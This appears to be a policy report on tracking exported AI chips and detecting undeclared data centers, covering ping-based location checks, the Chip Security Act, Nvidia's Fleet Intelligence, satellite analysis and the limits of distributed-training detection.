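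A result that holds in every scenario doesn't depend on a particular estimate of how much smuggling there is, but it still depends on the assumptions all the scenarios share. If pings were assumed to detect a reasonable share of diverted chips in every scenario, the simulation could not show what happens when smugglers learn to defeat the test wholesale. Cost per detected chip also doesn't reflect the strength of the evidence. A ping only gives grounds for suspicion, whereas an inspector who finds an empty rack has evidence for a court. The result is therefore a better guide to which method should come first than to how a government should divide its budget.

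### What it would cost, and whether it would deter anyone

Pings are cheaper than in-person inspections. Avellar estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. For a million chips, the network would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip a year, however often the regulator tested them. At that rate, monitoring 300 chips for a year would cost at most $3,750, which might be less than the cost of sending one officer to inspect them.

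In 2024, Brass and Aarne estimated a much lower cost of less than $1 million to set up a system and maintain it for several years. The number of landmarks may explain much of the difference. If Avellar's range covered 500 landmarks, each would cost $5,000 to $25,000 a year, and 50 landmarks at the same rates would cost $250,000 to $1.25 million a year. A basic system with the several dozen landmarks that Brass and Aarne had in mind might therefore cost close to the bottom of these estimates, while one that located chips precisely would cost more.

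Even the highest estimate, $12.5 million, is small compared with the trade the system is meant to police. It would buy roughly 400 chips at about $31,000 each. But these estimates cover only the firmware and the landmarks, not the work of examining flags. If each of the 18,900 flags in the first example took an hour to examine, that would occupy about ten people full-time for a year, not counting visits to data centers.

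Estimating how many smugglers would give up is much harder. Feldgoise said in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that trackers might make people less likely to try. A year later, after CSET had completed its study, he told Tavenner that the added costs could deter some smuggling, but that exactly how much was "unknowable."

Even a test that catches most diverted chips might not deter smuggling if investigators follow up too slowly. Suppose a smuggler buys $1 million worth of chips and can sell them in China for $1.5 million, but loses the $1 million if caught before the sale. On average, the trade is profitable unless the chance of getting caught is at least one in three. If a test flags 90% of diverted chips but investigators act on only a quarter of the flags before the sale, that chance is about 23%, so the smuggler still makes money on average.

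Real smugglers also risk prison, which could deter them even if the chance of detection were much lower. But a chip can't fail a ping test until somebody switches it on, and by then the smuggler may have been paid. Even after BIS adopted the method, a fall in the number of flagged chips could mean that fewer people were smuggling or that more smugglers had learned to pass the test.

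## What United States law and Nvidia require of chip owners

Location tests can catch violators only if chip owners have to take them. US law does not yet generally require owners abroad to prove where their AI chips are, but Congress is close to passing a bill that would require some kind of check. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that certain cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its monitoring software.

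### How an export license follows a chip

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export takes a chip out of the United States, a reexport takes it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer gives it a new user or use within the same foreign country. If a buyer in Singapore resells a chip to another firm there, the sale may therefore need permission from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS also applies its rules to many chips that have never been in the United States, because TSMC makes them with American technology.

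A company that needs a license tells BIS what it wants to ship, to whom and for what purpose. BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. A condition might forbid resale, or require the buyer to keep an inventory and admit inspectors. Nothing in the 2018 act seems to stop BIS from requiring a buyer's chips to respond to landmark servers, so it could impose this requirement on licensed exports before Congress acts. A buyer who breaks a condition can lose access to American goods. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, though this is less of a deterrent to people American police can't arrest.

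BIS can impose conditions only on exports that require a license. During most of the period when smuggling grew, companies could ship AI chips to Singapore or Malaysia without one, unless the buyer was headquartered in China or another restricted country. Megaspeed's suppliers, for example, needed no license, so BIS had no conditions to enforce. The November 2026 rule on remote access closed part of this gap by adding license requirements for both countries.

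### The diffusion rule and the H200 rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let about 18 close allies buy chips almost freely, kept the restrictions on countries such as China, and limited how many chips all other countries could buy. A data-center operator could have exceeded those limits by becoming an approved buyer, which required showing BIS that it could secure its chips and account for them. A cloud company in India, for example, would have had a commercial reason to accept better tracking, because it could then have bought more chips.

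In May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It instead published guidance on the warning signs of diversion. The guidance makes it harder for exporters to plead ignorance later, but it creates no general duty to check on a chip after it arrives.

The January 2026 rule on H200 sales sets detailed license conditions. The exporter has to certify that the sale won't delay American customers' orders. For any given product, the computing power the exporter ships to China can't exceed half of what it ships to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, and the Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers and keep out military users.

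These conditions mostly concern the sale and the buyer. Checking a chip's location has limited value once the chip can legally be in China, because a ping can't distinguish the approved buyer's building in Shanghai from a military institute across the city.

### Which chips the Chip Security Act would cover

The Chip Security Act would attach a legal obligation to every exported AI chip, whether or not the export needs a license, so it would have covered Megaspeed's purchases. Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a detailed version in June as an addition to the annual defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

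This version covers chips in export category 3A090, where BIS lists the restricted AI chips, along with computers that contain them and products with similar performance. A chip counts only if its maker designed or marketed it for data centers. That leaves out CPUs, network switches and gaming cards, even though some gaming cards are fast enough for useful AI work. TSMC would have no duties because the amendment exempts companies that manufacture chips without designing them.

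The main requirement would not cover many chips already abroad, because it applies when somebody exports, reexports or transfers a chip. A neocloud that bought 10,000 H100s in 2024 and kept them would have nothing new to do, but the requirement would apply if it sold them to another company after the rule took effect. However, Commerce would gain explicit authority to verify the location and owner of chips that have already left the country.

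### What would count as a check

Huizenga's version requires a "chip security mechanism," but a company could meet this requirement without changing the chip. On-site audits or inventories at the approved destination would count, as would ping-based verification through a trusted landmark server. Commerce could also accept any other method that shows "with significant confidence" that a chip hasn't gone to a forbidden destination.

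Under the remaining option, a company periodically states that all its chips are accounted for. This option would be open to companies headquartered in the United States and to others that Commerce considers reliable. The bill calls the statement an attestation, but it is the company's word, not a signature produced by a chip. An American company could use this option only if it kept continuous control of the chips, including during repair and disposal.

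Commerce could choose different methods for different regions and companies. It might let Microsoft certify its own data centers in Ireland while requiring a new cloud company in Malaysia to answer pings. That would be sensible, because a failed ping is better evidence of diversion where diversion is more common.

Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits need only be "periodic," which could let owners prepare for them. But periodic audits can still be unannounced, and Commerce could require that in its regulations.

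Two phrases in the June version could matter more. Commerce must require checks only "to the extent consistent with" recommendations that it will itself have sent to Congress, so it could limit what it has to require by recommending little. The checks must also use techniques that are feasible and appropriate on the date the act becomes law. A company could therefore argue that the law doesn't let Commerce require ping-based verification if nobody had made it work reliably by that date. Commerce could cite the H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own software in response.

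### Reports, records and waivers

Under the June version, Commerce's final rule may require companies to tell BIS whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations. These are the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others Commerce names. Companies would first get a reasonable time to repeat the check or repair the equipment, which would spare BIS many needless reports. They would also have to report evidence of tampering, such as an attempt to fake a chip's location.

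The amendment would allow Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and to demand the information for it from anybody involved in designing, selling, distributing or guarding the chips. This is a fairly strong legal basis for a chip registry because it extends beyond the first buyer. But Commerce wouldn't have to keep the record. Rehman wants Congress to require it, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. That seems right for frontier oversight, because regulators would need a record of all the chips to tell how many one company has. They couldn't work that out from pings, which can show that a particular chip is outside China.

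Commerce could also waive any of the act's requirements, though the conditions are demanding, at least on paper. It would have to find that the requirements put an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its existing powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

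### Kill switches and other limits

A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing makes a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The June version says that nothing in it "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require either, or anything else that could hinder how a chip works.

This wording doesn't order Commerce to require kill switches, but it doesn't ban Commerce from requiring them either. A separate clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. A chip company could reasonably argue in court that Congress didn't want kill switches, but the wording leaves Commerce some room to require them.

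The same list covers location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Better protection for a chip's secret key would probably involve such changes, so the first round of requirements is unlikely to produce chips that could withstand a hostile government.

Commerce would later have to study stronger methods, including ways to prevent tampering. Huizenga's text requires these studies to estimate how much it would cost to defeat each method on a large scale. Nobody has published such an estimate for ping-based verification, and it would be more useful for judging deterrence than another measurement of accuracy on computers whose operators aren't trying to cheat.

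### How the bill has changed

The original bill would have required covered chips to include a location-verification mechanism within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation. Later versions require a check for diversion and make location verification one way to do it.

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A reliable check for diversion, as far as practicable | A reliable check for diversion, as far as Commerce's recommendations support it |
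| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports to BIS | Compulsory for license holders with credible information | The final rule must require them when checks fail | The final rule may require them when checks fail |
| First study of stronger methods | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| If Commerce finds stronger methods appropriate | It must require them | It may require them | It may require them |

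The changes to the reporting duty are more mixed than the table suggests. U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) would have required a license holder to report a chip that was not at the location named in the license application, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. This included chips that moved between two permitted countries or changed hands within one, while the later versions concern only forbidden destinations. But under the 2025 bill, a license holder had to report only if it received credible information, and an exporter who had never needed a license had no application to compare with the facts. A duty to report failed checks would require a report when a chip does not respond, which is much more useful for finding missing chips.

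The main change to the deadlines came eight months before the Semiconductor Industry Association's public letter against the bill. A redraft from July 2025, U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), replaced 180 days with one year. Rehman assumes that the association's lobbying lengthened the deadlines. The public letter came too late to cause this change, though private lobbying could have. The same redraft changed chips "outfitted with" a mechanism to chips "secured by" one, which made it easier to count an inspection as a mechanism. An amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) that August still required a mechanism that permitted location verification, so the choice of methods was added later.

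### Where the bill stands

On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) confirms that the negotiated text includes the Chip Security Act. As of December 9, Congress had not passed the negotiated bill.

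The Chip Security Act looks likely to pass. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by Senator Banks's office, reported in July that Senate leaders planned to add it and two related bills to the defense bill (NDAA), which Congress passes nearly every year. The year before, Nvidia and the White House got another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defense bill. This time Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved all three bills just before Huang's public hearing.

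The other two bills are the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. Reuters described the Chip Security Act's part of the package only as new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Reuters that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act. The Chip Security Act may also have lost some of the clauses it had in June.

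If the bill still contains the deadlines it had in June and the president signs it at the end of December, Commerce would have to send Congress its recommendations by late July 2027 and propose regulations by late September. The checks would become mandatory by the end of 2027. Commerce's first study of stronger methods would come at the end of 2028, and the department could take until the end of 2030 to require them.

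Rehman considers this far too slow, given how fast AI is advancing. The first year is easier to justify than the rest, because estimates for building a basic ping system range from six months to four years, and Commerce also has to consult the public and write rules. But smugglers would have up to three years to learn how to beat the basic checks before stronger ones arrived. These dates are all deadlines, so Commerce could act sooner.

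### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, ahead of the deadlines, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, at first an optional service for customers who run large numbers of GPUs. The customer installs a program on its servers that sends readings to Nvidia, and can see them on a dashboard Nvidia hosts. The readings include power use, temperature, errors, how busy each GPU is and what software it runs. Nvidia said the program could read this information but could not change how a GPU worked.

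Those readings help a data center find faulty or idle chips, and the service can also help find missing ones. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the service combines the servers' readings with communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorized sites. The readings could also be useful on their own. If a thousand GPUs stop reporting on the same evening, someone may have switched off the building's power or moved the chips.

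Nvidia then began to make the service a condition of doing business. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring program to become official partners. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the tool is free and that Nvidia is also setting up a team for national security and global intelligence. Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) adds that Nvidia is tightening its controls on remote access.

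*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a report by The Information that neoclouds must name their customers and say how much capacity each one needs before Nvidia allocates chips to them. Nvidia has not published such a requirement and declined to comment. If the report is accurate, Nvidia will have information about the final users of its chips that BIS does not.

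Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small share of the world total, which was over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. The tool covers about 0.7% of that total if each monitored GPU equals one H100, and at most about 2% if each is a newer chip worth two or three H100s. It must cover a somewhat higher share of Nvidia's chips, because the world total includes chips from Google, Amazon and others. For comparison, Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs.

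The new requirement could raise the number a great deal, but Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. Its effect will also depend on whether it covers chips that neoclouds already own, and on what Nvidia does when a customer's chips fail the check or stop reporting. Nvidia's strongest threat is to stop selling to the customer, which should worry a company that wants next year's chips, though the threat reportedly didn't stop Megaspeed from getting chips.

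A requirement for neoclouds also misses some known smuggling routes. For example, the pass-through company alleged in the Super Micro case did not need to be a cloud provider or switch the servers on. The rule is better suited to a business like Megaspeed, which ran data centers and depended on Nvidia's approval to get started.

The Chip Security Act could give Nvidia's tool legal force. If Commerce accepted Nvidia's servers as trusted landmarks, a neocloud might satisfy the law by running software it already has. A false report would then violate export law, whereas today it may only breach a contract. But Commerce would have to decide how far to trust results from Nvidia, which profits from the customers it is checking. It would be safer for BIS or an auditor to run the landmarks, with Nvidia supplying the software and keys.

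### Whether tracking is feasible

Supporters of the bill cite the scale of smuggling. In March 2026 the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) pointed to a Financial Times report that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months. The group argued that BIS could not keep up with diversion on that scale, and that location verification would fill the gap.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's doubts about feasibility seem to conflict with Representative Foster's account of his talks with Nvidia. He describes Nvidia's reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review interview. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

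Foster wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia's decision to impose a location checker on its foreign customers supports his account. The two positions may also be compatible. Even if engineers can take just a few months to build a system that locates honest customers' chips, a trade association can still worry about whether its members will be liable when a smuggler fools the system.

The objection was stronger against the 2025 bill, which required location verification for every covered chip, than against the later versions. Under those versions, Commerce could require audits instead in any country where pings proved unreliable. Sending auditors everywhere would be expensive, but nobody doubts it is possible.

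### The fear of a backdoor

*Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, compares the bill to the Clipper chip. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed putting this chip in telephones to encrypt calls. The government would hold spare keys so that police with a warrant could listen in. A year later a researcher at AT&T revealed a serious design flaw. Only one commercial phone used the chip, and political support disappeared.

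The comparison with the Clipper chip is partly fair, because the government would also be asking companies to add a feature that customers don't want, and a mistake in it could affect millions of devices. But the Clipper chip gave the government a way to listen to private calls. With a ping, the government receives a signature on a random number and the time the signature took to arrive, and nobody can use these to recover a customer's data or control the chip.

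The Clipper flaw better supports a different worry, that people under surveillance can defeat it. The AT&T researcher, Matt Blaze, showed how users could keep the chip's encryption while preventing the government from using its spare key. Chip owners would have the same incentive to defeat a location check.

Some security risks would remain even if the check were harmless. A firmware update that adds a way to communicate with a chip also adds code that an attacker can study, and data centers would have to open their firewalls to the landmarks. An audit or a company's certificate avoids both risks, so a bank or defense contractor might reasonably prefer one of those to the pings.

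Huizenga's version deals with some of this. It does not direct Commerce to require anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity, and Commerce would have to prioritize confidentiality and security when considering stronger methods. Commerce would also have to propose ways to apply the rules in countries that restrict sending data abroad. The value of these provisions depends on the regulations Commerce writes. Publishing the firmware for outside experts to examine would probably reassure customers more than any clause in the act, particularly in China, whose government has accused Nvidia of hiding backdoors in its chips.

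### The chips at home

For overseeing frontier AI, the most important limit of the June version is that it does not direct Commerce to apply the requirements to chips in the United States. Fleet Intelligence is compulsory only for neoclouds abroad. Yet five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute, and many of the largest data centers are in the United States. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, could hold 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and the government would learn nothing about it from either measure.

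That is natural for a law about smuggling. If American companies certify their own foreign data centers, BIS will learn something about the chips they hold there, which are the smaller part of their total.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI briefly required companies in the United States to report large training runs and any computing cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, including the cluster's location and total computing power. That speed takes about 100,000 H100s, so Colossus 2 would be at about 14 times the threshold.

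The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defense. In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, before BIS finalized the regulation. A later president could probably use the same law to restore the duty without a vote in Congress, but the next president could remove it just as easily. A duty that Congress wrote into law would last longer.

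The states that regulate frontier developers have concentrated on safety practices. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It uses the same training threshold as the 2023 order, but it doesn't require anyone to register a cluster or say where the chips are.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further than a reporting duty. According to a November article in Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. The pause would be very hard to enforce without knowing where the largest American clusters are, so the new department would first need something like the 2023 reports.

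## Finding undeclared data centers from the outside

Registries, ping tests and reporting duties depend on someone handing over information, which a country hiding a data center won't do. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses the arms-control term "national technical means" for methods that need little or no access to the suspected country. The main such method for data centers is satellite photography, which analysts can supplement with evidence from heat, electricity use, paperwork and informants.

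### What a satellite photograph shows

The chips are indoors, so analysts look for the equipment that powers and cools them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: fan-topped cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators along the building, and a nearby substation that brings in power from the grid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

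These features vary from place to place. Substations in China and the United Arab Emirates are often indoors, and so are most water-cooled chillers.

Analysts prefer images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less, because they need to count cooling fans. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at the lowest price, photographing all of China once would cost more than $140 million. A government with its own satellites can search that widely, but researchers usually need a lead first. For example, Epoch AI read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, searched the county, and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana. It has also found sites by luck, including Amazon and Microsoft data centers it noticed while looking for one of Meta's.

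Construction is easier to spot than a finished building. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites take free, frequent, low-resolution pictures that show when somebody clears land or puts up a large roof. An analyst can compare these pictures over time and buy sharper images only of the places that look interesting.

### From cooling units to a chip count

An H100 uses about 0.7 kW. Its share of the server, network and cooling roughly doubles that to 1.4 kW, so 100,000 chips need about 140 MW. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate about 150 MW for the same number of H100s, while Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 6 MW for 5,000 scales to about 120 MW.

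To get from a photograph to a number of chips, the analyst does this calculation backwards, starting with the cooling. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling plant has to be about as large as the computers' power supply. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number and size of a unit's fans predict its capacity fairly well. It then calculates:

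*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

IT power is the electricity that the computers and network equipment use. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide, and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed almost exactly the same capacity.

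The second step is to divide by the power each chip needs:

*number of chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip*

Suppose a building's cooling implies 120 MW of IT power. An H100, with its share of the server and network, uses about 1.2 kW, so the building could hold about 100,000 of them.

Each step adds uncertainty. Given the cooling specifications, the true capacity could be between half and twice the estimate, although Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At that factor, the estimated 100,000 chips could really be 71,000 to 140,000. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

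The analyst also has to guess which chips are inside, usually from what the owner was buying when the building opened. According to figures that Scher and Thiergart cite, chips' performance per watt increases about 1.6-fold each year, so a building full of chips two years newer than the analyst guessed could do about 2.6 times as much calculation with the same power. The result is also only what the building could support, since some racks may be empty.

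According to FAS, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about chip numbers, chip types or power use. They were right about chip types, but Epoch AI's results suggest they were too pessimistic about power. It helps to compare the images with other evidence where it exists. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and chose 147 MW.

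### Huawei's site at Horinger

In November 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate for one of China's largest AI data centers, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, explain how they made it.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the north zone have far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye assumed they don't hold powerful AI chips and left them out. Four apparently complete buildings in the other two zones had dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 MW of IT power.

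They then looked for signs that these four were running. One image seemed to show water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had colored "ghosts" around them, which meant the blades were turning. Cottier and Bye concluded that three buildings were in use and that the fourth would be in use by December.

The chip count is based on the assumption that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, and the total came to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger therefore has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

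The range is wide, but even its upper end would be only about 12% of Colossus 2, so it seems safe to conclude that Horinger is far smaller, provided its chips are Huawei's. If the four buildings are about the same size, the three in use have around 215 MW of IT power, enough for nearly 180,000 H100s. If the owner had filled them with smuggled Nvidia chips, Horinger could have more than twice the estimated compute, and the photographs would not show the difference.

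Horinger is also an easy case in one respect, because Huawei doesn't hide the site and has published documents about the servers there. The estimate is good evidence that an outsider can measure a known data center to within a factor of about two, but much weaker evidence that an outsider can find an unknown one.

### Heat, electricity and paperwork

A thermal camera can help show whether a finished data center is in use. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone flight over a 50 MW data hall that was supposed to start up in October 2025. The cooling units on the roof were uniformly cold, so the hall wasn't running. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, but the inference is simple enough to trust. However, drones need access to the airspace, and a country that wants to hide a data center can refuse it.

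Electricity records can point to a site that photographs miss. A data center uses nearly the same amount of power day and night, whereas most offices and shops use much less at night. However, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that cryptocurrency mines have the same steady demand, and that the United States alone has 137 of them, some as large as 500 MW. This method also depends on the utility sharing its records, which a hostile government could forbid. Such a government could also power a data center without using the grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply between tens and low hundreds of megawatts, so a single large one could run 100,000 H100s.

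Paper records are most useful where the law requires companies to file them. American data centers normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often list the number and size of the generators. But the developer's name may be missing. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states and found that in most cases local officials had signed secrecy agreements and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies.

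Analysts have much less information about data centers in China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that published estimates of the country's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. They counted building by building and found more than 1,000 facilities and 24 GW of capacity. A hidden 140 MW site would add only 0.6% to that capacity.

Customs and sales records can show that equipment has gone somewhere unexpected, as they did for Nvidia chips in the C4ADS study. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) also suggests getting information from suppliers of other specialized data center parts, since a secret site has to buy those too. A country that makes its own cooling units and transformers could avoid leaving such records abroad.

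Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective, because a witness can report both that a building exists and what it is for. A large project needs hundreds of builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might talk, but a small one needs far fewer and so is less likely to be exposed this way.

### How much a search misses

Joshua Clymer tested a program that classifies buildings in satellite images as data centers or not. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center in the sample above 10 MW, which they estimate is roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that. Those four ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW, so the test doesn't show how well the program detects sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Also, nobody had tried to disguise the data centers in the sample.

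Larger sites are easier to spot mostly because of their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs large cooling towers or chiller plants, which look odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-meter container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

Epoch AI's database suggests how much a serious public search misses. It covers 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power, which Epoch AI estimates account for 46% of the world's AI compute as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. More than half is probably at sites outside the database. This doesn't measure how much a government would miss, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and on the United States, and has no intelligence service. But most owners of the missing compute aren't hiding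 it, which makes it easier to find.

### Places to hide

An ordinary data center is probably the simplest place to hide AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 MW, and most data center power does not go to AI. If the owner of a 50 MW site replaced some old servers with 5,000 H100s, the cooling on the roof might hardly change. The reasoning that let Cottier and Bye set aside Horinger's north zone would not work against an owner who deliberately hid chips this way. Hiding chips is even easier in some designs, such as Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious fans outside yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

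An underground data center is hidden from view but still has to get rid of its heat. Removing 140 MW of heat takes a lot of equipment or a large supply of cold water, although a state could put the cooling plant at a power station or chemical works, where it would look normal. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined owner might hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be difficult.

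An underwater data center would have plenty of cooling, and Teague and colleagues doubt that a thermal camera could detect one in operation except in shallow, calm water. Repairs are the main obstacle, because technicians can't open a sealed capsule on the seabed. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had an unexpected interruption about every three hours. Microsoft's experimental capsule off Orkney used 240 kW, so a 150 MW cluster would need about 625 like it. Ships would have to lay them and their cables in view of satellites. Teague and colleagues consider underground or disguised sites on land more likely.

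### Splitting a training run

A developer can also avoid building a large site by using distributed training. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, say these methods cut the communication between chips by a factor of a thousand or more.

Suppose a model has a trillion numbers, each stored in two bytes, so each site has to send 2 terabytes at every exchange. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, that takes about 27 minutes. If a training step takes ten seconds, exchanging after every step would be far too slow. If the sites exchange only once every 1,000 steps, they calculate for nearly three hours between exchanges, and the connection is fast enough.

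Training across several buildings already works at large scale when the links are very fast. Google trained Gemini Ultra in multiple data centers, using its own network and exchanging results in the usual way. The evidence that this works over slow links is weaker. When Scher and Thiergart reviewed the field in 2024, most of the progress had been in small experiments. Rahman (2026) writes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that recent advances could allow frontier-scale training without a large data center, but this is a judgment about what is possible and doesn't describe a completed training run.

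Scher and Thiergart consider 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites, with 5,000 at each. At 1.4 kW per chip, each site would need 7 MW, which is about as much as 6,000 American homes use and is within the range that Clymer's test didn't cover. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state willing to break an agreement would accept a 30% higher cost to spread its chips out this way.

Splitting the project across 20 sites also gives investigators more chances to find it. If they have a 10% chance of finding each site, independently of the others, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one. With a 2% chance per site, that falls to 33%. One discovery may be enough to prove that a country is cheating, and records or staff at that site might lead to the rest.

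Some proposals would require detecting far smaller groups of chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a proposed agreement that would require countries to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s use about 22 kW, or as much as 20 homes, which is too little to detect from space. An agreement with such a low limit would therefore have to rely on chip records and informants.

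### Whether to follow chips or look for buildings

Scher and Thiergart give three reasons for tracking chips rather than data centers. The first is that small sites are hard to find. The second is that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. Inspectors who searched every medium-sized data center would find no AI chips in most of them, and would have to ask for access to some that run classified government networks. The third is that the supply chain is narrow, with fewer than 20 factories making AI chips. They think watching data centers might be enough for domestic rules, where evasion is less of a worry.

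The argument is convincing for chips that leave the factory after tracking begins. It doesn't apply to chips that never entered a registry, such as those that smugglers have already moved into China. An American registry also wouldn't include the Ascend chips at Horinger. Looking from outside may be the only way to find these chips until the Chinese government agrees to declare them.

Sales records can at least help investigators estimate the maximum number of hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten start with 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million untraced. A million H100s in one place would need 1.4 GW and be very hard to hide, but they could also be split into ten clusters of 100,000 or 200 sites of 5,000.

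*An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes comparing chip producers' sales records with the chips that each country declares, then checking satellite images and electricity use as a precaution. That order is sensible, but the task is less straightforward than the essay claims. The comparison would show how many chips were missing but not where they were, and satellites are worst at finding the kind of site that would hold them.

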